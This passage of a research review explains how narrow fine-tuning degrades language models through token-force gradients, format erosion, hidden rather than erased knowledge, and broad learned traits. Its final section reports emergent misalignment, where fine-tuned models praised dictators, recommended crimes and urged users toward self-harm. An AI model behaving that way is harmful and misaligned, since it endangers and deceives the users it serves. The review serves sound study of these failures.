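Each gradient contains the same simple piece. If $e_y$ is a list of zeros with a one at the position of token $y$, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores is

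$$g = e_y - \pi$$

Ren and colleagues call $g$ the token force. It is positive for the target token and negative for every other token, in proportion to the model's probability for that token.

The rest of the gradient describes how the weights affect the raw scores. In the last step of a language model, a matrix $w$ with one row per token converts the final hidden state $h$, the model's internal summary of the context, into those scores. Ren and colleagues separate this matrix from the layers below it and simplify the path through the layers, which gives

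$$\Delta(o,u) \approx \eta\,(g_o^\top g_u)(h_o^\top h_u) \;+\; \eta\,(w^\top g_o)^\top (w^\top g_u)\, S$$

where $S$ adds up the similarity of the two contexts' hidden states at the earlier layers, plus a small term for shared input tokens.

The first term is a direct channel, which depends on whether the two forces push the same tokens in the same direction. In the second term, $w$ comes between the forces, so a push on one token also affects tokens with similar rows in the matrix, even if the two forces have no token in common. In a test of matching English MMLU questions to their translations, where few tokens overlap, adding the second term raised the formula's accuracy from 48.8% to 62.5%.

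Hidden states in these models tend to point in similar directions, so the similarity terms are usually positive, even for unrelated prompts. The forces therefore mostly determine whether an update helps or harms the existing behavior, while the similarity of the contexts affects how strongly. This is why a change of form can spread so far. Training on a law question can affect the answer to a mathematics problem, as long as the two answers compete for probability at the same point.

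A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the tokens are "A", "To" and "The". A multiple-choice question calls for "A", and the model's probabilities are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The force for this existing behavior is

$$g_o = (1,0,0) - (0.90,\,0.05,\,0.05) = (0.10,\,-0.05,\,-0.05)$$

A mathematics solution in the training set begins with "To", and there the model's probabilities are (0.30, 0.60, 0.10):

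$$g_u = (0,1,0) - (0.30,\,0.60,\,0.10) = (-0.30,\,0.40,\,-0.10)$$

Their dot product is −0.030 − 0.020 + 0.005 = −0.045. The result is negative, so learning to begin the solution with "To" makes the letter "A" slightly less likely on the multiple-choice question.

How much less likely "A" becomes depends on the learning rate and the hidden states. If $\eta\,(h_o^\top h_u)$ is 0.1, the direct channel lowers the log-probability of "A" by 0.0045, and its probability falls from 0.900 to 0.896. A hundred such updates would lower it to about 0.57. In real training, the effect weakens as the model learns the new form. Once the model gives "To" a probability of 0.95 in mathematics solutions, with 0.03 on "A" and 0.02 on "The", the dot product is a tenth of its former size.

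Token forces can also explain the shuffled-label result. At the start, mT5 gives little probability to either "True" or "False" on an RTE prompt. At this stage, each example lowers the probability of whatever the model would have output, and together the examples raise the probability of both labels. If the model represents the prompts similarly, swapping the labels of two examples leaves their total effect the same. Once the model splits its probability evenly between the two labels, an example labeled "True" and one labeled "False" push in opposite directions, so it starts to matter which prompt has which label.

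The derivation covers only a single small update. Ren and colleagues extrapolate from it to whole training runs and check the result by experiment. Their simplified formula is least reliable at the start of training. It gets the size of the interactions roughly right, but with all layers included, it predicts whether an update helps or harms no better than chance. These predictions improve sharply over about 100 updates of one example each. Wang and colleagues found that form dominates in this early period, so the evidence for an early effect must come from their directly computed gradients, not the formula.

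### Collision and erosion

Ren and colleagues argue that updates can damage an existing behavior through collision, where one or a few updates conflict strongly with it, or through erosion, where many weak conflicts add up, as in the three-token example.

They detect potential collisions by the squared length of the training token's force, which they call its energy:

$$E_u = \|g_u\|^2 = 1 - 2\pi(y_u \mid s_u) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid s_u)^2$$

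Energy ranges from 0 to 2 and is high when the model is confident of one token but the training answer contains another. If $q$ is the total probability on wrong tokens and $m$ is the largest probability on any one of them, then $E_u \le q^2 + mq \le 1 + m$. So an energy above 1.8 means the model gave a single wrong token a probability above 0.8.

The mathematics update above has an energy of 0.26. If the model had given "A" a probability of 0.96 and the other tokens 0.02 each, the update toward the same target would have had an energy of 1.88, and its dot product with the multiple-choice behavior would have been −0.144, about three times as large. Such conflicts, where the model is confident in a token other than the target, are common in off-policy training data and rare in on-policy data.

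The main example of erosion is the effect of mathematics training on MMLU answers. MMLU questions are multiple-choice and should be answered with a letter, but the model also gives some probability to openings such as "To solve this". Training on mathematics solutions reinforces those openings, and probability gradually shifts to them from the letters.

Ren and colleagues measured this by training three chat models on 50,000 problems from OpenMathInstruct-2, a public collection of worked solutions with the final result in a box. This training set is several times the size of a typical narrow one. They then asked the models MMLU questions and told them to return only A, B, C or D. Each cell gives the value before and after training.

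| Model | Did not simply return a letter (%) | Put the result in a box (%) | First-token probability on A–D | Correct choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.5 → 99.9 | 1.8 → 67.6 | 0.95 → 0.20 | 54.5 → 47.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.9 → 88.1 | 0.0 → 21.3 | 0.96 → 0.37 | 55.4 → 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4 → 63.7 | 0.0 → 53.3 | 0.98 → 0.40 | 69.4 → 68.1 |

The last column counts a choice as correct even if it appears inside a longer answer. Qwen3-4B lost barely a point on that measure, while its instruction following collapsed. The failures also resemble the training data. Besides using boxes, the models began to write out derivations, which raised the share of answers longer than 200 characters from between 2% and 4% to between 37% and 76%. Their new default is longer than the old one, the opposite of what happened to the models trained on short factual answers. However, the smallest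 model lost 6.6 points in correct choices, a large enough drop that the change in form alone may not explain it.

### Leaving out the extreme updates

If a few severe conflicts caused most of the damage, skipping them should reduce it. Ren and colleagues repeated the training without the tokens whose energy exceeded a threshold. The table shows results for the two larger models. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, measures what they learned.

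| Model | Training | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) | First-token probability on A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 85.2 | 83.2 | 0.98 |
| | All tokens | 89.2 | 69.9 | 0.40 |
| | Energy up to 1.5 | 87.8 | 68.6 | 0.44 |
| | Energy up to 1.0 | 79.5 | 71.2 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 62.6 | 71.2 | 0.96 |
| | All tokens | 76.8 | 58.2 | 0.37 |
| | Energy up to 1.5 | 74.2 | 60.8 | 0.51 |
| | Energy up to 1.0 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 0.85 |

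The threshold of 1.5 preserved most of the gain in mathematics but restored little of the lost instruction following. The stricter threshold of 1.0 restored most of Llama's lost letter probability, but only because the model no longer learned any mathematics. Ordinary learning also needs some energy, and the stricter threshold also removes many tokens that carry the content of a solution.

Ren and colleagues conclude that limiting energy prevents collisions and leaves erosion largely intact. At higher learning rates, it increasingly protected the average of four general abilities but hardly changed the letter probability. Two results make this separation less clean. At five times the normal learning rate, a related method that gives less weight to confident conflicts improved Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores by only 1.1 points on MMLU and 0.9 on IFEval. The threshold of 1.5 also visibly changed Llama's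 letter probability. But most of the loss of form remained in every model that still learned the task, so extreme updates can't be its main cause in these runs.

### Changing the labels around the answer

Erosion depends on how similar the forces and the contexts are, and changing the format of the training data should make both less similar. Ren and colleagues tested this with two pairs of labels: "Question:" with "Answer:", and "Problem:" with "Result:". They first taught base models to answer MMLU questions with a letter under one pair. They then trained the models on GSM8K under either the same pair or the other one, and measured how often they still gave a letter under the original labels.

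| Labels for MMLU | Model | Before mathematics (%) | After, same labels (%) | After, other labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question/Answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 44.8 | 99.5 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 100.0 | 68.6 | 100.0 |
| Problem/Result | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 86.0 | 99.0 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 82.4 | 99.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 100.0 | 88.4 | 96.1 |

Using different labels for the two tasks prevented nearly all of the loss in the MMLU format, but the damage appeared in the mathematics format. Qwen3-4B learned MMLU under "Question" and mathematics under "Problem". It then gave a letter 99.99% of the time with the "Question" labels and only 13.3% of the time with the "Problem" labels.

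Its mathematical skill, however, barely depended on the labels. The same model solved 67.6% of the GSM8K problems under "Question" and 67.1% under "Problem". The skill carried over to a format in which the model had never practiced it, but the form of the answers mostly didn't. This is the best evidence for the view, because it separates the two effects within a single model. Compatibly, Sun and Dredze found that Llama 3 8B did about equally well on its trained tasks whether the test prompts used the training layout or a plain instruction.

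Chat models are a harder case because they already have habits from earlier training that the researchers didn't choose. In the OpenMathInstruct-2 training, putting the mathematics under "Problem" reduced the share of MMLU answers under "Question" that ignored the instruction from 63.7% to 31.5% in Qwen3-4B and from 88.1% to 42.5% in Llama. Llama's share was then lower than before any training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the share hardly changed, from 99.9% to 99.5%. All three models still learned as much mathematics.

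Changing the labels did not reliably protect chat models when the team trained them on GSM8K instead. Qwen3-4B's compliance under "Question" fell from 86% to zero after training with the same labels and to 32% with the other labels, so the change partly protected it. Llama fell from 92% to 48% with the same labels and 44% with the others. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with lower compliance after training with the other labels (53%) than with the same ones (73%). Ren and colleagues note that each model lost more compliance when trained in the format it had originally followed better. That pattern holds for all three models, though by only a few points in Llama, and it is a weaker claim than the one they tested on base models.

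Making the training data look as different as possible from chat is also not enough to protect instruction following. *The Future of Facts* (2026) first trained chat models on plain factual sentences without a chat template, which strongly degraded instruction following. It then placed every sentence in the user's turn, which left the assistant's turn out of the training. The paper gives no figures for the degradation, but the result is evidence against a simple rule that damage stays within the format of the training data.

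### When the training format does not restore accuracy

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) reports a counterexample to a stronger version of the view, in which fine-tuning only ties abilities to a format, so that restoring the format restores the ability.

One study trained Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology, with eight short documents before each question. Some models were given relevant documents that supported the correct answer, and others were given documents from an unrelated field. The models trained with relevant documents learned to depend on them. When the test documents pointed to a wrong answer, the 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 22.3%, compared with 39.0% for its counterpart trained with irrelevant documents. It also scored lower than its counterpart when neither was given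 documents.

The prompt format could explain that second result, since every training question came with documents. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore tested the models again with eight irrelevant documents before each question, which matched the training format without revealing the answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Untrained, no documents | Trained with irrelevant documents, tested with none | Trained with relevant documents, tested with none | Trained with relevant documents, layout restored |
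|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 23.4 | 28.6 | 23.2 | 23.1 |
| 1.7 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 37.2 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 48.7 |
| 8 | 57.9 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| 14 | 63.5 | 64.7 | 58.4 | 58.2 |

Restoring the layout recovered essentially none of the lost performance. This shows that a narrow training set can teach a strategy, in this case reading the answer from the prompt, that still hurts performance after the layout is restored. The experiment doesn't directly test whether short or boxed answers become a default, because it varied the material before the question and kept the form of the answers the same.

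At 0.6 and 4 billion weights, the models with relevant documents finished close to their untrained scores, so they trailed the others mainly because they had learned less, not because they had forgotten. The largest model, however, finished 5.1 points below its untrained score. Using the original layout did not recover those points, so a change in the default form of its answers can't explain the loss.

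## The view that old behavior is hidden rather than erased

A fine-tuned model may fail at an old task because it has lost the ability, or because it still has the ability but no longer applies it. Supporters of the second explanation find it implausible that a few hundred updates could erase what a model learned over much longer training. If they are right, the old behavior should be recoverable with, for example, a different prompt, some training on other examples, or a small change to the weights. A model may stop applying an ability because it has learned a new default form for its answers, but this view also covers cases in which the old and new answers have the same form.

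### Inferring the task from the prompt

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed an early version of this view in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). They suggested that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference toward the new task. To test this, they made prompts look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same ability. Since most fine-tuning data are in English, they translated the prompts into other languages, and the models regained some of the abilities they had apparently lost.

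Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, put a similar idea into an equation. With a sum over possible tasks $\tau$, it reads

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\tau} P(y \mid \tau, x)\, P(\tau \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The factor $P(\tau \mid x)$ is the probability that the model treats the prompt as task $\tau$, and $P(y \mid \tau, x)$ describes how it answers if it does. On this view, fine-tuning mostly changes $P(\tau \mid x)$.

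Suppose a model treats a request for a letter as letter writing 90% of the time and as a short factual question the other 10%. If it writes a good letter 80% of the time in the first case and never in the second, it succeeds 72% of the time overall. Fine-tuning that swaps the 90% and the 10% lowers its success rate to 8%, even though the model is as good at writing letters as before.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the inferred task inside the model. They gave it prompts containing solved examples with shuffled labels, which usually lead to wrong answers. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on correctly labeled examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They took the ten heads with the largest effect to be the ones carrying the task. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the task's function vector.

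HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text. In one series of experiments, adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag raised fine-tuned models' scores by an average of 7.3 points. In another, subtracting the newly trained task's vector raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The subtraction is stronger evidence that the old behavior was hidden rather than erased, because it adds nothing from the original model. The gain from adding a vector may also be somewhat overstated, since the researchers tried five layers and reported the best result.

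An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024), bears more directly on instruction following. Jiang, Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on six tasks in succession and tested the same knowledge in two ways. In one test, the model continued a plain statement, such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the other, it was told to pick the answer from a numbered list. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen by 10.24 points with instructions but risen by 1.93 points without them. The model evidently still had the knowledge, though this comparison alone can't show whether the ability to follow the instruction was hidden or gone.

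Changing the prompt does not always help. Accuracy fell by 14.67 points when Jiang and colleagues added solved examples to the instructions, which should have made the task clearer. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for Llama 2 7B Chat. After training on a series of classification tasks, the model lost an average of 4.5 points on four general tests when the prompts had no solved examples, and 19.6 points when they had five. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning also distorts how the model infers a task from examples. That may be right, but if the view that old behavior is hidden is compatible with both a prompt that restores an ability and one that makes things worse, experiments with prompts can't do much to test it.

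### Recovering facts that the retraining leaves out

A stronger test is to retrain the model on part of the old task and evaluate it on the rest. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using invented biographies so that they could control exactly what the model knew. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 fictitious people, covering six attributes such as birthday, university and employer. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and finally about 20,000 new ones.

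Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 updates on the new people, and later rose only slightly. To find out whether the facts had survived, the team took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half.

The two halves did not overlap, so a model that had lost the tested facts should have scored close to zero. But copies from the first 150 updates scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training on the new people still scored 96%. Zheng and colleagues call this apparent loss spurious forgetting.

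The old and new tasks both consist of short questions and answers about people, so a change in the default form of the answers doesn't readily explain the collapse. The team attributes it to a loss of task alignment, the ability to apply existing knowledge to a task. Changes in the weights partly support this. The first 150 updates changed the weights within nearly the same set of directions as the earlier question-and-answer training had, and the team concludes that they largely undid that training. Later updates changed the lower layers, which process the input first, in quite different directions.

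With the input embeddings and the seven lowest layers frozen, the model finished with 44% accuracy on the old questions, up from 11% with ordinary training, and still learned more than 99% of the new answers. The best of four other methods that stored no old data reached 23% at a similar level of new learning. Freezing prevented only part of the collapse, since the model could reach 96% on the old questions after retraining.

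Freezing layers can also lower performance when the model has more to learn. Freezing six layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 51.5% when it had to learn corrected facts, although freezing three layers raised its final average score on a series of eight instruction tasks from 47.4 to 53.2. In a separate safety experiment, Zheng and colleagues found that lost refusals also returned after training on ten examples of refusing.

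### Why old facts can disappear together

None of this explains how a few updates could hide thousands of separate facts at once. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They also used invented biographies, but split the possible answers for each attribute, such as home city, into two halves. They trained a small Transformer on two groups of 2,000 people, with group A's answers drawn from one half and group B's from the other. They then trained it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

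Recall of group A dropped to 12%, partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, and then slowly declined. Recall of group B fell much less. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly, without a collapse.

Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a much simpler model that looks up answers by means of keys. Each fact $i$ has a key, which is a vector representing the question:

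$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e_i$$

All keys share the part $\mu$, while $e_i$ is a random direction specific to the fact. For example, questions about hometowns share the same wording but contain different names. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. Both $\mu$ and $e_i$ have length 1, and random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two keys is close to $\alpha$.

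The model multiplies a key by a weight matrix $W_1$ to get a hidden state, $h_i = W_1 k_i$, and a second matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each possible answer. Let $\delta_b$ be the gradient of the loss on new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state. One small update on $n$ new facts, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W_1 = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_b \delta_b\, k_b^\top$$

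The model never trains on old fact $a$, but its hidden state depends on the same matrix and therefore changes too:

$$\Delta h_a = \Delta W_1 k_a = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\eta\,\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average of the $\delta_b$. The last expression no longer contains anything specific to fact $a$. To a close approximation, then, every old hidden state moves by the same amount in the same direction, and the movement is faster when the keys have more in common.

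For this to matter, the errors on the new facts must not cancel out when averaged. Suppose there are four possible hometowns. Boston and Chicago belong to group A's half, and Denver and Austin belong to the half that the new people use. Before training, the model gives each city a probability of 0.25 for a new person. The error in each score is that probability, minus 1 for the correct city:

| | Boston | Chicago | Denver | Austin |
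|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error when the answer is Denver | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Error when the answer is Austin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Training moves the scores in the opposite direction to the error. The two new facts push the individual scores for Denver and Austin in opposite directions, but both raise that pair of cities relative to Boston and Chicago. If the new answers were spread equally over all four cities, every average would be zero and there would be no common push. This is consistent with the lack of a collapse in that version of the experiment.

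Suppose the answer to an old fact is Boston, and the model scores Boston at 5 and each of the other cities at 1. If the common shift eventually lowers the scores of Boston and Chicago by 2.5 each and raises those of Denver and Austin by 2.5 each, Boston scores 2.5, Chicago −1.5, and Denver and Austin 3.5 each. The model now gives a wrong answer, but Boston is still four points ahead of Chicago.

The trained Transformer behaved similarly. At its lowest point, it recalled only 12% of group A's facts, but it still ranked the correct answer first within group A's half of the answers for 86% of the group's facts. Palit and colleagues also calculated the average change in the output scores for each attribute and subtracted it from the scores for every old fact about that attribute. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline.

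### How normalization can bring them back

The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step in Transformers that rescales each hidden state, here to a fixed length. Suppose a hidden state has a common part of length $s$ and, at right angles to it, an individual part of length $\sigma$. After normalization, the length of the individual part is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

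If $\sigma$ is 1, this fraction falls from 1 when there is no common part to 0.45 when $s$ is 2. So as the common part grows, the information that distinguishes one fact from another becomes weaker.

Early in training, the individual parts of the new people's hidden states make the model confident in wrong answers. Growth in the common part weakens the individual parts, which reduces the error. Once the model has learned the right answers, the same weakening increases the error, so training begins to shrink the common part. The old facts share this part with the new ones, so they become readable again as it shrinks.

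Palit and colleagues derive the rate of change of $s$, under the simplifying assumption that $s$ and $\sigma$ are the same for all new facts:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the hidden state. $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how strongly the common direction favors the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the sign of the bracketed expression determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. At the start, $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative, and both make the shift grow. Then $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ drops to nearly zero, because the predictions for the new people have moved to the correct half of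 the answers and the common direction can't distinguish among them. When $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive, the shift starts to shrink.

Without normalization, the equation reduces to $ds/dt = \alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, which has no term to reverse the shift. In simulations without normalization, group A collapsed and never recovered.

The approximation for $\Delta h_a$ leaves out small changes that differ from fact to fact. Nothing in the model reverses these changes, and they accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors. Palit and colleagues call the result "erosion", a term Ren and colleagues use for a different effect, the gradual shift in answer form.

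Their simple model makes it possible to separate the two kinds of loss. When recall of group A was lowest, removing the common part of the weight change raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 updates, the same correction raised recall from 55% to only 91%, and the remaining nine points of loss were erosion that it could not undo.

### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

These experiments were designed to meet the conditions for a collapse. To see whether a collapse also happens in an ordinary language model, Palit and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They tracked 422 facts from a public collection, 87% of which the model recalled at the start. They then trained the model on one of two kinds of new facts, with answers that never began with the same token as an old answer.

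Some of the new facts were about invented people, with employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages assigned at random. The others were about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. An invented name gives no clue to the answer, but the type of product does, since a car is likely to come from a carmaker.

Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, although the model was not training on them. The model had been getting 54 old facts wrong. For 47 of these, it had already ranked the correct answer above all other possible answers, but it had ranked some continuation that was not an answer even higher. The new documents always gave an answer at that point, and every old fact that the model newly got right was one of those 47. This is a small but clear case in which learning the form of an answer revealed hidden knowledge.

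Recall then fell with both kinds of new facts. When the new facts were about invented people, recall partly recovered as the model learned them and then eroded, but with real products it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues' explanation is that the common direction continues to help with products because it indicates which kind of manufacturer to expect, so training never removes the shift. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

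If the shift hides the old facts in both cases, removing it should bring them back in both. The tracked facts come from prompts with varied wording, so there is no single hidden state to correct. The team therefore edited the weights. For each of 112 weight matrices, they took the difference between its current and original values and split it by singular value decomposition:

$$W(t) - W(0) = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

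Each term is a matrix that maps one input direction $v_i$ to one output direction $u_i$. The $\sigma_i$ (unrelated to the $\sigma$ above) are the terms' sizes, in descending order. A change that all the new facts make together should be concentrated in the first term, so the team subtracted $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$ from each matrix. As a control, they subtracted a random matrix of the same kind and size.

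| New facts | Updates | Old facts recalled (%) | Same, top direction removed | Same, random direction removed | New facts recalled (%) | Same, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

Removing the top direction restored most of the lost facts in every row, including facts that never came back on their own after training on products. The random edit had no effect. The removed term accounts for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical weight change.

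The edit also undid some of the new learning, but this can't account for its whole benefit. Subtracting the whole weight change would restore the original model, so subtracting part of it might just return the model to an earlier stage of training. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing models with equal recall of the new facts. When ordinary training on products had taught the model 34% of the new facts, it recalled 73% of the old ones. An edited model that also knew 34% of the new facts recalled 88% of the old ones.

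Fine-tuning also made the model worse at predicting a sample of ordinary text, and the edit brought its loss back close to the original value. This suggests that the effect extends beyond the tracked facts.

### Real loss and relearning

Erosion is one reason to doubt that all forgetting is spurious. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, provide more evidence of damage to individual facts. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it knew. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new answers. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The questions and answers had the same form in both runs, so the new content must have caused the fall.

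The damage depended on how closely the new subjects resembled the old ones. The team invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points, and the random identifiers by at most 4. Smaller sets of 10,000 facts, with two intermediate kinds of name, showed a steady progression:

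| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities inside the original model | Fall in accuracy on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Mixed, with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Mixed, with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Parts of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Here the new answers were real countries, as the old ones were. Palit and colleagues saw slow erosion rather than a collapse in a similar setup. Even so, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the old fact is gone, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may come from impaired recall.

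Longer training seems to make losses harder to reverse. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 base models on general instruction data for up to ten passes. They then trained copies from each stage on plain web text resembling the original pretraining data, to make the models familiar with that kind of text again. For the 7-billion-weight model, this restored scores on two knowledge tests after up to about four passes of fine-tuning, but not after more. For the 13-billion-weight model, the limit was two passes. Some restored models scored higher than the original, so the additional training must have added something new, and a restored score doesn't measure only what survived fine-tuning.

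The same difficulty affects other repairs. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached small correcting networks to fine-tuned models and trained them on general tasks. They then trained another network to generate such corrections for models fine-tuned on different subjects, without further training on those models. Six models repaired with the generated corrections reached 93.4% of the base models' average general score and kept 99.5% of their own specialized performance. This transfer to new subjects suggests that different fine-tuning sets do similar damage. But the correcting networks have about ten million weights and learned from labeled answers to general tasks, so they may supply part of the missing ability themselves.

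Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem for facts because they tested facts that the retraining didn't cover, so their experiment shows that the facts survived. But the model practiced answering questions during retraining, so it may have partly relearned that skill. Quick recovery is good evidence that a behavior survived only if a model that never had the behavior would take longer to learn it.

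This matters for format compliance, which is closer to a skill than to a stored fact. Narrow fine-tuning seems to meet the conditions for a common shift. The training prompts share a chat template and often their wording, the answers share a form, and the models use normalization. It is therefore reasonable to infer that part of the loss of format compliance is a common shift toward the new form, which would leave the old behavior largely intact.

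It is less clear whether further training would reverse such a shift. It did not for real products, where the common direction stayed useful, and a direction that favors short answers might likewise stay useful throughout training on short answers. The terse models of Shi and colleagues had still not regained their format compliance after 300 updates. A direct test would be to remove the top direction from each weight change in one of those models and run IFEval again.

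## The view that the model learns a broader trait than the task

A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of bad medical advice could learn, for example, to give bad advice only about medicine, to give bad advice about everything, or to write as a careless or malicious person would. All of these lower the training loss, which measures only the medical answers. Some researchers argue that the model learns whichever is easiest for it to represent, and that this is often a general character or style it could already produce. This would explain why fine-tuned models sometimes behave in ways that appear in neither the training answers nor the original model's answers. Explanations based on a new default form or a hidden skill can't easily account for such behavior.

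### Insecure code and hostile answers

The main evidence is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful or hostile behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make it praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). It also told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a quick way to make money (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

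Most answers remained normal. In these experiments, another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and about 50 or more for coherence. By this rule, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of the answers to 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

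Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The training answers were almost identical, so their form can't explain the difference. What changed is what the code suggests about its author. Giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious, but writing it on request for a course is not.

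This control doesn't always give the same result. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both versions, the model gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version, while the original model gave none. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice tends to have a much larger effect than fine-tuning on insecure code, and later researchers have mostly used those datasets.

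### Why a broad lesson can be easier than a narrow one

A toy model with two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 2 for every request for advice, and the second is 1 for medical requests and −1 for financial ones. Training adds a pair of weights, and the model's recklessness is the dot product of those weights with the hidden state. The training examples are all medical, and each has a target recklessness of 1.

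| Weights | Recklessness on medical requests | Recklessness on financial requests | Length of the weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.20) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| (0.25, 0.50) | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |

Both solutions fit the data perfectly, but the narrow one, which confines recklessness to medicine, needs a weight change 25% larger. If we shrink that change to the length of the broad solution's, it reaches only 0.8 on the medical requests. Gradient descent that starts from zero and uses only medical examples moves the weights in the direction (2, 1), which leads to the broad solution. The narrow solution needs extra weight changes to distinguish medicine from other subjects, and these don't improve the fit to the training data.

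Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared broad and narrow solutions in real models. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the broad solution was much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrower solution among ordinary training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but produced clearly better behavior on other subjects. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest such advantage was about two points on a 100-point scale. In general, the better a run fitted the financial data, the worse the model behaved elsewhere. This doesn't prove that narrow solutions are rare, because all the runs used the same data and none of the schedules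 encouraged the model to treat finance differently from other subjects.

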